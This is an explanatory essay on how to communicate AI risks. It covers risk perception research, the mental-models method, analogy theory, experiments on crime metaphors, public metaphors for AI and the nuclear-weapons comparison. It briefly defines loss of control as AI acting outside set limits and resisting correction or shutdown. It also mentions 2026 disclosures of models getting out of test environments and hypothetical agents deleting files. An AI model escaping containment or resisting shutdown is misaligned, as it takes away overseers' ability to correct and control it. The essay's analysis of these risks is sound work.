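# Communicating AI hazards to engineers, companies and the public, and the use of analogies

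## What does it mean to communicate a risk well?

Some people who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) systems think these systems are dangerous, and they have to explain the danger to engineers, companies and the public. They compare AI to nuclear weapons or a rival species, issue warnings, set up tests in which a system misbehaves, and collect reports of systems that have already misbehaved. This is risk communication, the exchange of information about a risk between the people who study or create it and the people who must make decisions about it. The field is decades older than the current worry about AI, and most of its lessons come from nuclear power, chemical plants and medicine.

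*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023) treats risk communication as a means to a good decision about a potential harm. *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a handbook from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes risk communication from public relations by its commitment to accuracy and its avoidance of spin.

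### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its probability and severity. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as email or a command line) is a hazard if it has permission to delete a company's customer records, even if it never deletes one. The size of the risk depends on how often such agents delete records by mistake and on whether the company keeps backups.

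Expected loss combines probability and severity by multiplying the chance of an event by its cost. If the agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of wiping the records, and this would cost $50 million, the expected loss would be 0.0001 × $50,000,000 = $5,000 a year. If the same company ran a customer-service chatbot that mistakenly granted a $10 refund about 500 times a year, the expected loss from those refunds would also be $5,000 a year (500 × $10).

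The two sums match, but a sensible manager may still treat the two risks differently, since the company can pay for the refunds out of petty cash and might not survive the wipe. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes a similar disagreement that was one of the first discoveries in the study of risk perception. Experts and laypeople could agree on how many deaths a technology causes in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is, possibly because laypeople give more weight to its potential for catastrophe. He argues that research can address how large that potential is, but that how much weight it deserves is a question of public policy. So when a specialist points to a low average and the audience stays worried, both may have the numbers right and disagree about how much weight to give a catastrophe.

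"AI risk" can mean at least four things. Misuse is a person using a system to do harm, such as by defrauding someone or breaking into a network. An accident happens when a system fails at the job its operators gave it and causes harm nobody intended. Loss of control means a system acts outside the limits people set and they cannot correct it or switch it off. The extreme case is existential risk, in which AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The fourth is harm to workers and users, such as lost jobs or damage to the mental health of people who confide in chatbots.

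These hazards differ a lot in how their probabilities can be estimated. Job losses and harms to users leave records that researchers can count. A worldwide loss of control has never happened, so any estimate of its probability rests on argument and expert judgement. An audience therefore learns very little from a figure for "AI risk" unless the speaker says which hazard it refers to.

### From publishing figures to finding out what people believe

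Fischhoff describes the history of risk communication as a series of strategies, each of which its practitioners hoped would be enough. At first, the experts in charge of a technology worked on making it safe and saw no need to talk to the public. When outsiders would not trust them to work in private, they released their numbers, largely as the analysts had produced them. Then they tried explaining the numbers, and after that they pointed out that people already accepted similar risks. Later they described the benefits, learned to treat people courteously, and finally invited the public in as partners. Fischhoff says this is a personal reconstruction and that nobody has documented the history systematically. He also doesn't think the later strategies replace the earlier ones, because a partnership still needs correct numbers.

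Two of these failures bear directly on AI. First, listeners who have heard only confident experts may mistake an honest range for evasion, or conclude that one scientist's guess is as good as any other's. Second, telling people that a new technology is no riskier than something they already do ignores its benefits. People can reasonably accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and refuse a small one that brings none. Fischhoff cites a manual for chemical plant managers that includes a table of risk comparisons, along with repeated warnings in capitals that using the table could severely damage a manager's credibility. An analogy, which applies a conclusion about a familiar thing to a less familiar one, can be misused in the same way.

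The psychologist Paul Slovic helped explain why correct figures settled so few arguments. He and his colleagues asked experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. The groups gave much the same ratings. They put nuclear power at or near the bad end of every characteristic, rating its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic grouped such characteristics mainly under dread and unfamiliarity. He argued that well-meant policies may fail if regulators do not understand how people think about hazards.

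*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of survey data from American adults, applies this scheme to AI, which it treats as high in novelty and low in perceived control. This is a premise of the analysis, though a plausible one. If it holds, AI will tend to alarm people more than a familiar hazard with the same expected loss, and how alarmed they are will be a poor guide to how likely harm is.

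By 1989 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had stopped treating risk communication as one-way messages from experts to everyone else. It described an interactive exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups and institutions. That principle is good but too general for deciding what to put in a leaflet. *Our Mental Models Approach* (M. Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) offers a procedure, which starts from the rule that a message should concentrate on what people need to know and do not already know. Morgan and colleagues write that communicators break this rule remarkably often because they ask technical experts what people should hear and then pass the draft around the office for approval.

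A mental model, in this usage, is the set of ideas a person draws on to work out how a hazardous process behaves. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe the method in five steps:

1. Researchers ask members of the audience what they are trying to decide, and ask scientists what they know that bears on it.
2. They draw the science as an influence diagram, a chart of factors joined by arrows, where an arrow means that knowing one factor should change a prediction about another. This is the expert model.
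3. They hold open-ended interviews with members of the audience, so that people describe the hazard in their own words.
4. They compare the interviews with the diagram. Gaps can turn up on either side, and the experts may have to add factors that they had missed.
5. They write a message that confirms what people have right, supplies what they lack and corrects what they have wrong. Then they ask readers to think aloud as they go through it, and revise.

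*Risk Communication*, the book-length account by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, also includes a questionnaire after the interviews. A few dozen interviews can reveal that a belief exists, but finding out how common it is takes a larger survey.

The results often surprise the experts. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report that people thought it was a lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump, when householders can readily fix the problem. A leaflet full of correct exposure figures would not correct that belief, and people who hold it have little reason to test their houses. In Kenya, it was the experts who lacked information. Farmers were rejecting a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses, and the experts had not realised that shoppers were afraid of the chemicals.

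In the FDA guide, Fischhoff describes a study in which he and two colleagues interviewed first-time mothers about vaccinating their children, then checked publicly available messages against the mothers' concerns. Vaccine sceptics addressed those concerns better than public health officials did. Some of the mothers worried about bad reactions, and although the officials had the better science, they did not present their own view of vaccine safety in their messages.

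The method is harder to apply to AI because it needs an expert model. Experts could agree on one for radon, but researchers still dispute which factors belong in a diagram of loss of control and which way some of the arrows point. A communicator can still use the method, but must include these disputes in the diagram and tell the audience about them. The interviews are worth doing regardless, because they do not depend on the experts agreeing.

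### Three audiences and their decisions

What people need to know depends on the decisions they face. By the FDA guide's test, information belongs in a message if it might change the choices of a significant fraction of its users. Fischhoff gives the example of an operation on the neck arteries that lowers the risk of stroke but carries risks of its own. In one analysis, learning about the risk of death should lead 15% of patients to decline the operation. The figure is 5% for the risk of stroke, 3% for facial paralysis and 0.01% for broken teeth. A surgeon should not hide the risk of broken teeth, but a patient who remembers only the first three risks knows most of what matters to the decision.

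By the same test, different people need different facts about AI. Technical staff decide whether an agent can write to a live database, which tests a system must pass before release, what gets logged, and whether to raise an objection. To make these decisions, they need to know how a failure happens, under what conditions, and in how many trials it occurred. An estimate of the chance of human extinction this century would change few of these decisions, although it might change where an engineer chooses to work.

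Company leaders can release a product or hold it back, pay for more testing, and give someone the authority to stop a deployment. They weigh revenue and competition when they make these choices, so a warning without a likelihood, a cost and a proposed action is hard for them to use, even if they believe it.

Members of the public have the least direct control over how AI systems are built. As individuals, they choose whether to use a chatbot or let a child use one, and what work to train for. Collectively, they vote and press for laws, and advocates mainly address them in this role. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want messages that create public demand for rules on AI. They argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions settle the policy when an issue ranks low among the public's concerns.

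### Persuasion and accurate understanding

In the FDA guide, Noel Brewer of the University of North Carolina quotes two definitions of a successful message and credits both to a 1989 report on risk communication. The first is a standard of persuasion, under which a message succeeds "to the extent that it contributes to the outcomes its sponsor desires", so the test is whether people came to believe or do what the communicator wanted. Under the second, a message succeeds "only if it adequately informs the decision maker". This is a standard of accurate understanding, which requires the message to leave people with a truer view of the risk.

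A talk can persuade someone that a risk is serious and still make her estimate of it less accurate. Suppose that a hundred companies install similar AI agents and that twenty of the agents will cause a serious data loss. A manager puts the chance at 5% for each agent, then hears an alarming talk and raises it to 90%. Her estimate has gone from 15 points below the true rate of 20% to 70 points above it.

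Forecasters score stated probabilities by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

- At 5%, her score is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² ≈ 0.18.
- At 90%, it is 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.90² = 0.65.

After the talk, her forecasts scored worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% for every agent. But if eighty of the agents were going to fail, the same talk would have improved her score from about 0.72 to 0.17. The shift is the same size in both cases, so its size doesn't show whether her calibration, the match between how likely she thinks failures are and how often they happen, got better or worse.

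The right standard depends on the message. Brewer thinks it is appropriate to aim directly at changing behaviour when the best course is clear. During a recall of contaminated eggs, the FDA wanted people to avoid the eggs, not to weigh the pros and cons of eating them. When the best course is unclear, as with treatment after a raised prostate test result, he wants people to have the information and choose by their own values. Some advice about AI, such as not giving an untested agent the passwords to a live system, is like the egg recall. The question of how far a country should slow AI development seems much more like the prostate case, except that one person's choice also binds everyone else. A campaign that persuades people on such a question without informing them in effect makes the decision for them.

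Trippenbach and colleagues judged their messages by the first standard, testing them on 1,063 people to assess each theme's potential to mobilise. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last. They also recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, though they acknowledge that such stories can make people think an outcome is more common than it is. This is a reasonable way to build a campaign, but it doesn't show whether the audience came away with a better estimate of any risk. A message can also be detailed and precise, yet hardly anyone learns from it. Brewer's example is the package insert for a prescription drug, which is printed in tiny type on paper folded half a dozen times.

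Accuracy is harder to measure for hazards without a track record. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the existential risk posed by unrestrained AI development from 50% to 70%. Surveying the audience can't establish whether 70% is nearer the truth. Researchers can still test people on questions that have answers, such as what a system did in a particular test, whether an incident was a demonstration or a real-world event, and how widely informed estimates differ.

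People who test a risk message also have to choose their questions carefully. In the FDA guide, Julie Downs of Carnegie Mellon warns that people judge their own knowledge badly, and that an audience that has just heard about the risks of smoking will tend to give the answers it thinks the researcher wants. She prefers to give people a validated test of the facts, rather than ask how much they learned, and to compare their scores with those of a randomly assigned group that never saw the message.

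## How does an analogy explain, and when does it prove anything?

Few people who make decisions about AI know how the systems work inside, so a speaker often explains them by analogy to something familiar. The familiar thing is called the source, and the thing the speaker wants to explain is called the target.

Teachers introduce electric circuits with an analogy to water flowing through pipes. The battery corresponds to a pump, the wire to a pipe, the current to the rate of flow, and a resistor to a narrow stretch of pipe. Pupils who know that a narrow pipe reduces the flow can work out that a resistor reduces the current before they see an equation.

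The psychologist Dedre Gentner published an influential account of this process in 1983, under the name structure mapping. Her main claim is that people match the two things by the relations among their parts, and that it matters much less what the parts look like. For the circuit, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The pupil pairs parts that play the same role. A battery looks nothing like a pump, but each drives a flow around a loop.
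2. She drops features that play no part in the match, such as the wetness of water.
3. She gives most weight to relations that hang together. The pump raises the pressure and the pressure drives the flow, so each fact helps to explain the next. A single isolated similarity is worth less.
4. She finds something she knows about the source but not yet about the target, and supposes that it holds there too. This inference is the new idea that she gets from the analogy.
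5. She checks the inference against the target. If someone cuts a pipe, the water pours out, but if someone cuts a wire, the current stops.

At the fifth step the pupil needs knowledge that she can't get from the analogy. She has to study circuits to learn that a cut wire behaves differently from a cut pipe.

A teacher can also compare current to a crowd pushing through gates, which leads to different inferences than the water picture does. Two gates side by side let more people through than one, just as more current flows through two resistors wired side by side than through one. The water picture works better for batteries, because two pumps in a row push harder than one. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) cites earlier research in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on which picture they had in mind.

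They also describe Brian Bowdle and Gentner's proposal about what happens when a comparison becomes familiar. People who first hear crime described as a beast may look for ways the two are alike. After hearing it many times, they remember the most striking similarities and can use them to reason about crime without working out the comparison again. A metaphor, which describes one thing in the words of another, can therefore lead people to conclusions that nobody has argued for and that they may never have checked.

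### Illustration and argument

A teacher who compares electric current to water in pipes is using the analogy as an illustration. Physicists have measured currents, and the comparison only helps pupils understand the results. In an argument by analogy, the comparison is itself the reason for believing the conclusion. A reader can tell which one a speaker is using by removing the comparison and checking whether the audience still has any reason to agree.

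In 1965, officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration argued over whether Vietnam was "more like Munich" or "more like Korea". Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, implied that the United States should escalate, while Korea stood for a quagmire it should stay out of. The Rockefeller Foundation judges both comparisons misleading. Without them, each side would have had to say what North Vietnam wanted and what a larger war would cost, which neither precedent could show.

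The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), set out what a better argument from analogy needs. She sorts the features of the source into those the target shares, those it lacks and those nobody has yet established either way. The feature that the speaker infers in the target comes from this last group. She also requires a causal connection, within the source, between the shared features and the inferred one.

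An engineer might warn that a new AI agent with access to every system could do a lot of damage in its first week, like a new contractor with keys to every room. The analogy supports the warning because the two share broad access and light supervision, which do lead to damage with contractors. Sharing only a start date wouldn't support it. The differences also matter, because contractors may be careful partly to avoid losing their job or ending up in court, and an agent faces neither. If fear of dismissal keeps most contractors careful, the agent is a bigger risk than the comparison suggests.

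Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposes a similar test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The speaker must state how the shared features are linked to the conclusion in the source. There must also be reason to think that the same link could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. An argument that passes makes its conclusion plausible enough to take seriously, but doesn't prove it or give it a probability. This is a serious limit for an audience that wants to know how likely a harm is.

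Some analogies can support stronger conclusions even when nobody knows the mechanism. Toxicologists infer from a chemical's effects on rats that it may harm people, sometimes without knowing how it does the damage. They can do this because they have compared rats and people for many chemicals and have some idea how often the results carry over. Nobody has a similar record for comparisons between AI and earlier technologies.

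### The cigarette comparison, written out

People who want governments to regulate AI sometimes compare it to cigarettes. In its weakest form, the comparison is only that AI, like cigarettes, is a technology that might do more harm than good. This gives the listener no evidence about AI, and it may distract her, because she may take it to be the speaker's argument and start arguing about cigarettes. Such a comparison is useful mainly when someone doubts that a category exists or has never heard the term for it. A person who thinks all technology is beneficial might need reminding of cigarettes, and one who doesn't know what "dual-use" means will understand it faster from the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

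The comparison becomes an argument when the speaker draws a conclusion from it: governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI too. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Governments are right to regulate cigarettes.
2. They are right to do so because cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments should regulate any technology of which that is true.
3. AI may do more harm than good.
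4. Therefore governments should regulate AI.

People usually leave the second line unspoken in conversation, though the argument depends almost entirely on it. The line is probably too broad. Many products might do more harm than good by someone's reckoning, and few people would want the government to step in every time. There are also several other reasons to regulate cigarettes, and not all of them carry over.

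| Reason for regulating cigarettes | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Smokers become addicted | Perhaps for some chatbot users, but not for an agent that manages a database |
| Tobacco companies misled the public | This would need its own evidence about AI companies |
| Smoke harms people nearby who never chose it | Yes, where a system can harm people who don't use it |
| Researchers have counted the deaths | Not for a worldwide loss of control, which has never happened |

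An opponent can also attack the first line. By some estimates, smokers cost taxpayers less over a lifetime than non-smokers because they die younger. The two sides could then argue about public health spending for an hour without learning anything more about AI. A speaker who expects this objection would do better to use a different example.

Of the four reasons, harm to bystanders applies best to AI, and it supports an argument that doesn't depend on cigarettes: governments should regulate a technology when it exposes people to serious harm that they haven't agreed to and can't avoid by their own choices; some AI systems do this; so governments should regulate those systems. This claim is narrower, and a listener can ask which systems, what harm and how likely it is. The original comparison also didn't establish what kind of regulation would help. Health warnings and age limits influence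 people who are deciding whether to smoke, but they would do little to stop a developer from releasing an untested system.

Cigarettes can then serve as one piece of evidence for the general rule, since many governments have acted on it in regulating them. But the speaker also has to consider other technologies that put bystanders at risk, including those that governments have left alone. In court, a precedent has some force even if the earlier decision was a mistake, because judges value consistency, but that reason rarely applies to a debate about AI policy.

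Hesse's test also applies to arguments against worrying about AI. One such argument is that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so there's no reason to fear AI that is better than people at other things. Calculators and such AI share superhuman ability at some task, but calculators are harmless because they do only the sums someone enters. The argument fails the test because an agent with access to email and a command line isn't limited in this way.

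Someone who spots the flaw in a weak analogy may later use it to dismiss a better argument for the same conclusion. Psychologists call this inoculation, because hearing a weak version of an argument can build resistance to a stronger one. If an engineer first hears about AI risk through the cigarette comparison, she may decide that the whole case rests on treating software like tobacco, and stop listening before anyone mentions the agent's permissions.

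Applied to AI analogies, this is a prediction based on experience with such arguments, not a measurement of how often listeners react this way. It's still plausible enough to affect where a speaker uses an analogy. Speakers have time to answer the obvious objections in a long conversation, but not in a headline or a short post. Using several analogies also helps, because it shows the audience that the case doesn't depend on any one of them, though the speaker then has to explain how each one differs from AI.

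### Comparing the sizes of risks

A company may tell its neighbours that its plant is less likely to kill them than driving to work is. This is also an analogy, meant to show that because they accept the risk of driving, they should accept the risk from the plant. The unstated premise is that anyone who accepts one risk must accept every other risk of the same size, whatever the benefits.

In the manual for chemical plant managers that Fischhoff cites, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic ranked types of risk comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The highest-ranked types compared the same risk at two different times, a risk with a regulatory standard, or different estimates of the same risk. They ranked comparisons between unrelated risks, such as a plant's emissions and driving, last.

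The ranking is easy to apply to an AI agent. A vendor might report that the agent deleted files it should have kept in 4 of 100 trials in March and 1 of 100 in June. A manager can use this to judge whether the repairs are working, although with so few trials the difference could be chance. If the vendor instead says that the agent is less likely than a fire to ruin the company, the manager learns nothing about how the agent fails or how to make it safer.

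Emilie Roth, Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues tested the ranking in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They asked four groups of people how acceptable they found 14 example statements from the manual. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the order that Covello, Sandman and Slovic had predicted, so even three specialists with long experience of risk communication could not reliably predict which comparisons people would object to. This doesn't justify the comparison with driving, though, because the study asked whether statements were acceptable, and people can accept a statement but learn nothing from it, or learn something false.

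### Do metaphors change people's judgements?

A speaker who argues by analogy states a conclusion that listeners can dispute, but a metaphor often has no stated conclusion. To test whether metaphors still affect judgement, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran five experiments about crime in a fictional American city called Addison.

They first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or wild beast. Everyone asked about the virus wanted to find the source and stop the virus from spreading, and everyone asked about the beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in people's ideas about crime.

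In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in the city of Addison, all with the same figures for reported crimes and murders. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that crime was a virus infecting the city. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools or help for the poor. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 students pointed to the metaphor, while most pointed to the statistics.

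The later experiments, with adults recruited online, narrowed down the cause:

- In the second, the two versions differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", in the first sentence. Enforcement was the choice of 71% and 54%.
- In the third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The difference disappeared (64% and 65%), so merely thinking about the word was not enough.
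- In the fourth, people chose which of four issues to investigate before giving advice. After reading "beast", 40% chose the police or the prisons, and after "virus" 22% did.
- In the fifth, the researchers moved the metaphor to the last sentence, and it made no significant difference to the same choice (31% and 36%).

Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude from the last two results that an early metaphor affects how people understand what comes after it. For example, the crime report says that the city's "defense systems have weakened", and a reader may understand this differently after "virus" than after "beast". They also compare the effect with political differences. The metaphors shifted support for enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points in the second and fourth experiments, while the gap between Republicans and everyone else was about 8 points. They calculated the second experiment's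 figure after reclassifying answers that asked only for more police.

If the effect is real, it should worry anyone who wants an audience to understand a risk. Both groups had the same facts about Addison, and the word "beast" is no evidence that prison works better than schools. The word would still have influenced which policy some people chose, though most of them believed they had based their choice on the numbers.

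Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported similar results in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where people chose from a list of measures. The metaphor affected even those who could not remember it afterwards. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers set out to check this study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014).

Steen and colleagues had three objections to the earlier study's design. It had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" had pushed them away from it. The researchers had not asked people's views beforehand. And phrases elsewhere in the text, such as "in good shape" and "succumbed to", might have kept the metaphor going, in which case the effect would not come from one word. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that began "Crime is a problem", and rewrote the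 text without the supporting phrases. In their first two experiments, they also asked people to rank the measures both before and after reading.

They ran one experiment in the Netherlands, with 253 people, and three in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026. None showed any effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. They made the last one larger because the first three would probably have missed a small effect. By their counts, 53% of people who read "beast" in the last experiment chose an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% who read "virus" and 56% who read "problem". With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between beast and virus is about 7 points either way. A gap of 17 points, like the one in the second experiment of 2011, would almost certainly have shown up.

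Reading about crime at all did seem to move people toward enforcement. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means that someone's top two measures were both enforcement, the Dutch average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 after it, and the average in the first American experiment rose from 0.75 to 1.15. The rise was much the same for all three words. Some of it may come from the questions, which asked about the country's ten largest cities before the text and about one troubled city after it. Steen and colleagues add that a report of a sudden outbreak of crime may make enforcement look like the natural response. Three of the five measures on the list also counted as enforcement.

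This doesn't settle the dispute. The 2011 experiments did not use the list, and people may be more open to a metaphor when they propose their own solution than when they rank someone else's. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later repeated their studies and reported the effect again in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They stressed that public opinion on issues such as crime shifts over time, which makes experiments from different years harder to compare. Steen and colleagues accept that metaphors may sometimes matter, and want researchers to find out when. On this evidence, a communicator shouldn't count on a single well-chosen word to change anyone's mind, or assume that a careless one is harmless.

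Steen and colleagues raise the possibility that readers rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand the subject. Most adults have a settled picture of crime and can do without a metaphor for it. Fewer have a settled picture of how an AI agent goes wrong, so a metaphor about AI might affect readers more, but this is an untested guess.

### What the public compares AI with

People come up with their own metaphors for AI without waiting for experts to supply them. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand a month for twelve of those months. They asked each person to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing "AI is like ... because ...". They kept 11,790 answers after removing those that appeared to be written by a chatbot or were otherwise unusable.

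They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 2% compared AI to an animal, 1% to a god and 0.5% (57 people) to a thief, usually of other people's writing or art.

Advocates often compare AI to nuclear weapons or a rival species, but neither appears among the 20. A few answers come close, with some people mentioning the Terminator and one calling AI a tame wolf that "has potential to be dangerous". But Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, so someone who thinks it very dangerous could still answer "a search engine". The answers are more useful as a quick version of the mental-models interview, because they show what an audience already has in mind. A speaker who warns that an agent may act outside its instructions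 will often be talking to people who picture a calculator or a better Google, neither of which acts unless someone uses it.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer for how human-like, warm and competent it made AI sound. To score human-likeness, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because people say "he is a teacher" far more often than "it is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they measured how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words people associate with those qualities.

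Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. More people described AI as a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer as a computer or a search engine. But these scores measure wording, and someone who calls a chatbot an assistant may still know that it's a program.

The metaphors also correlated with trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and the three scores a further 6%, for a total of 21%. For willingness to use AI, the total was 18%. People tended to trust AI more if they described it in terms that suggested warmth or competence, or compared it to a brain or a god, and less if they called it a thief.

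Cheng and colleagues say that these data can't establish cause and effect. A person may trust a chatbot because she thinks of it as a friend, or call it a friend because it has been useful to her. Everyone also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so the metaphor may have influenced those answers. The statistical model leaves nearly four-fifths of the variation in trust unexplained.

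They still recommend that designers and company leaders choose their words carefully, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". That advice seems right for responsibility. Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch take a similar view in a 2025 paper on radiology, described in Making Science Public's research survey *Metaphors for AI*. They argue that calling a system an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the radiologist, while "tool" keeps it there. But "tool" also hides a hazard, because an agent with a company's passwords, unlike a hammer, can take a long series of actions before anyone looks. A communicator who wants people to hold the operator responsible and also to expect the system to act unsupervised will need to say both explicitly, because neither "tool" nor "assistant" conveys both.

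The vocabulary of AI safety has the same problem. Making Science Public recounts Jack Stilgoe's reply to a headline in which the head of the AI company Anthropic warned that, without guardrails, AI could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether we should move to a different path if this one is dangerous. A guardrail keeps traffic on a road that someone has already decided to build, so a reader who accepts the word may not ask whether the road should be there. The survey found no academic study of "guardrails" and "alignment" as metaphors.

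Neither the crime experiments nor the survey by Cheng and colleagues varied the analogy for an AI hazard. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups the same account of an AI failure and change only the comparison. One group might read that the agent was like an unsupervised contractor, another that it was like a faulty machine, and a third would get no comparison. The researchers would then need to ask participants what the company should do and test what they had understood. Readers of the contractor version might see more quickly why the agent's access should be limited, but they might also conclude, without support from the account, that the agent meant to do the damage.

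## Is AI like nuclear weapons?

An analogy can affect policy without changing public opinion, if officials or judges treat a new technology as a case of something they already know. Matthijs Maas describes how this happens in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of 55 analogies for AI. He sorts them by what they describe:

- what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box)
- how it works (an optimisation process, autocomplete on steroids)
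- how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave)
- how people use it (a companion, a judge, a weapon)
- its side effects (a pollutant, a threat to human survival).

Maas argues that metaphors can influence policy at five stages. The first is invention and investment. For example, calling electric cars "computers on wheels" may have kept engineers interested in them during a slump. Metaphors can also affect which academics study a technology, whether officials see it as a problem, and which remedies they consider. Calling AI a product suggests using product-safety law, which doesn't address dangers that arise during development. Finally, metaphors can affect how courts apply existing law.

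The influence of an analogy is easiest to see in court, where a judge has to put a chatbot in one legal category or another and the analogy can determine who is liable. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of this protection if judges treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for its false statements if they treat it as a creator of content.

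The evidence for the earlier stages is weaker. The US military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and Maas says this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the United States might have set up a similar command whatever it called the internet, because it would still have had networks to defend. Maas also cites the 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, but Steen and colleagues later looked for the effect it reported and did not find it.

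Maas doesn't think there is a correct metaphor for AI. He suggests asking which features a metaphor highlights, which it hides and which policies it favours. He lists nuclear weapons among the analogies for how people use AI, with AI seen as a "critical strategic asset". He notes that this analogy draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and the spread of the technology. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear analogy appears to have prevailed over all the others.

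### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The best-known example is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center, an American non-profit, had persuaded leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign a one-sentence statement about the risk that AI causes human extinction. They agreed that the world should make reducing this risk "a global priority", as it should with other dangers to whole societies, for example nuclear war and pandemics.

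This is a claim about priority. It doesn't imply that AI causes harm in the way nuclear weapons do, since pandemics are on the same list and cause harm very differently. It doesn't give a probability either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear war had a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would kill a billion people, while an AI catastrophe had a 1 in 800 chance and would kill all eight billion. Expected deaths would be ten million in both cases, so someone could give the two equal priority while thinking the AI catastrophe one-eighth as likely.

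The press release's headline went further: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made a similar change. The experts had not signed a claim that the two risks were about the same size, but readers who saw only the headlines would have thought they had.

According to the statement's preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a short statement might help. Its brevity probably also made it easier to sign. When people support the same policy for different reasons, lawyers call it an incompletely theorised agreement. The disadvantage is that readers don't learn why the signatories are worried.

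Others have taken the comparison further. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the agency that regulates American nuclear plants. Each of these claims depends on a different relation between the two technologies.

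### Could AI cause as much destruction?

The causal chain from the technology to deaths is shorter and more certain for nuclear weapons than for AI. A bomb releases a huge amount of energy, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what that does to a city. Gibbons points out that much of the harm from AI would happen after a company has released a model and someone has used it to make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Each step could fail, or someone could prevent it. An AI catastrophe might still be as severe as a nuclear war, but nobody has comparable evidence that it would be.

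Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of a *Foreign Affairs* article, argues that AI has not had a moment like Hiroshima, which turned a theoretical danger into an undeniable one. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, but these incidents had not caused large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives.

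Another difference is that AI is released to the public. Governments keep their warheads under guard, whereas AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and crops would fail far from any explosion. The essay likens this to AI disrupting systems that people everywhere depend on, for example by spreading disinformation and degrading democratic debate. The comparison suits harms that build up gradually and interact. But it's an extreme image for political polarisation, and it isn't evidence for or against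 an AI takeover.

### How physicists examined an extreme claim in 1942
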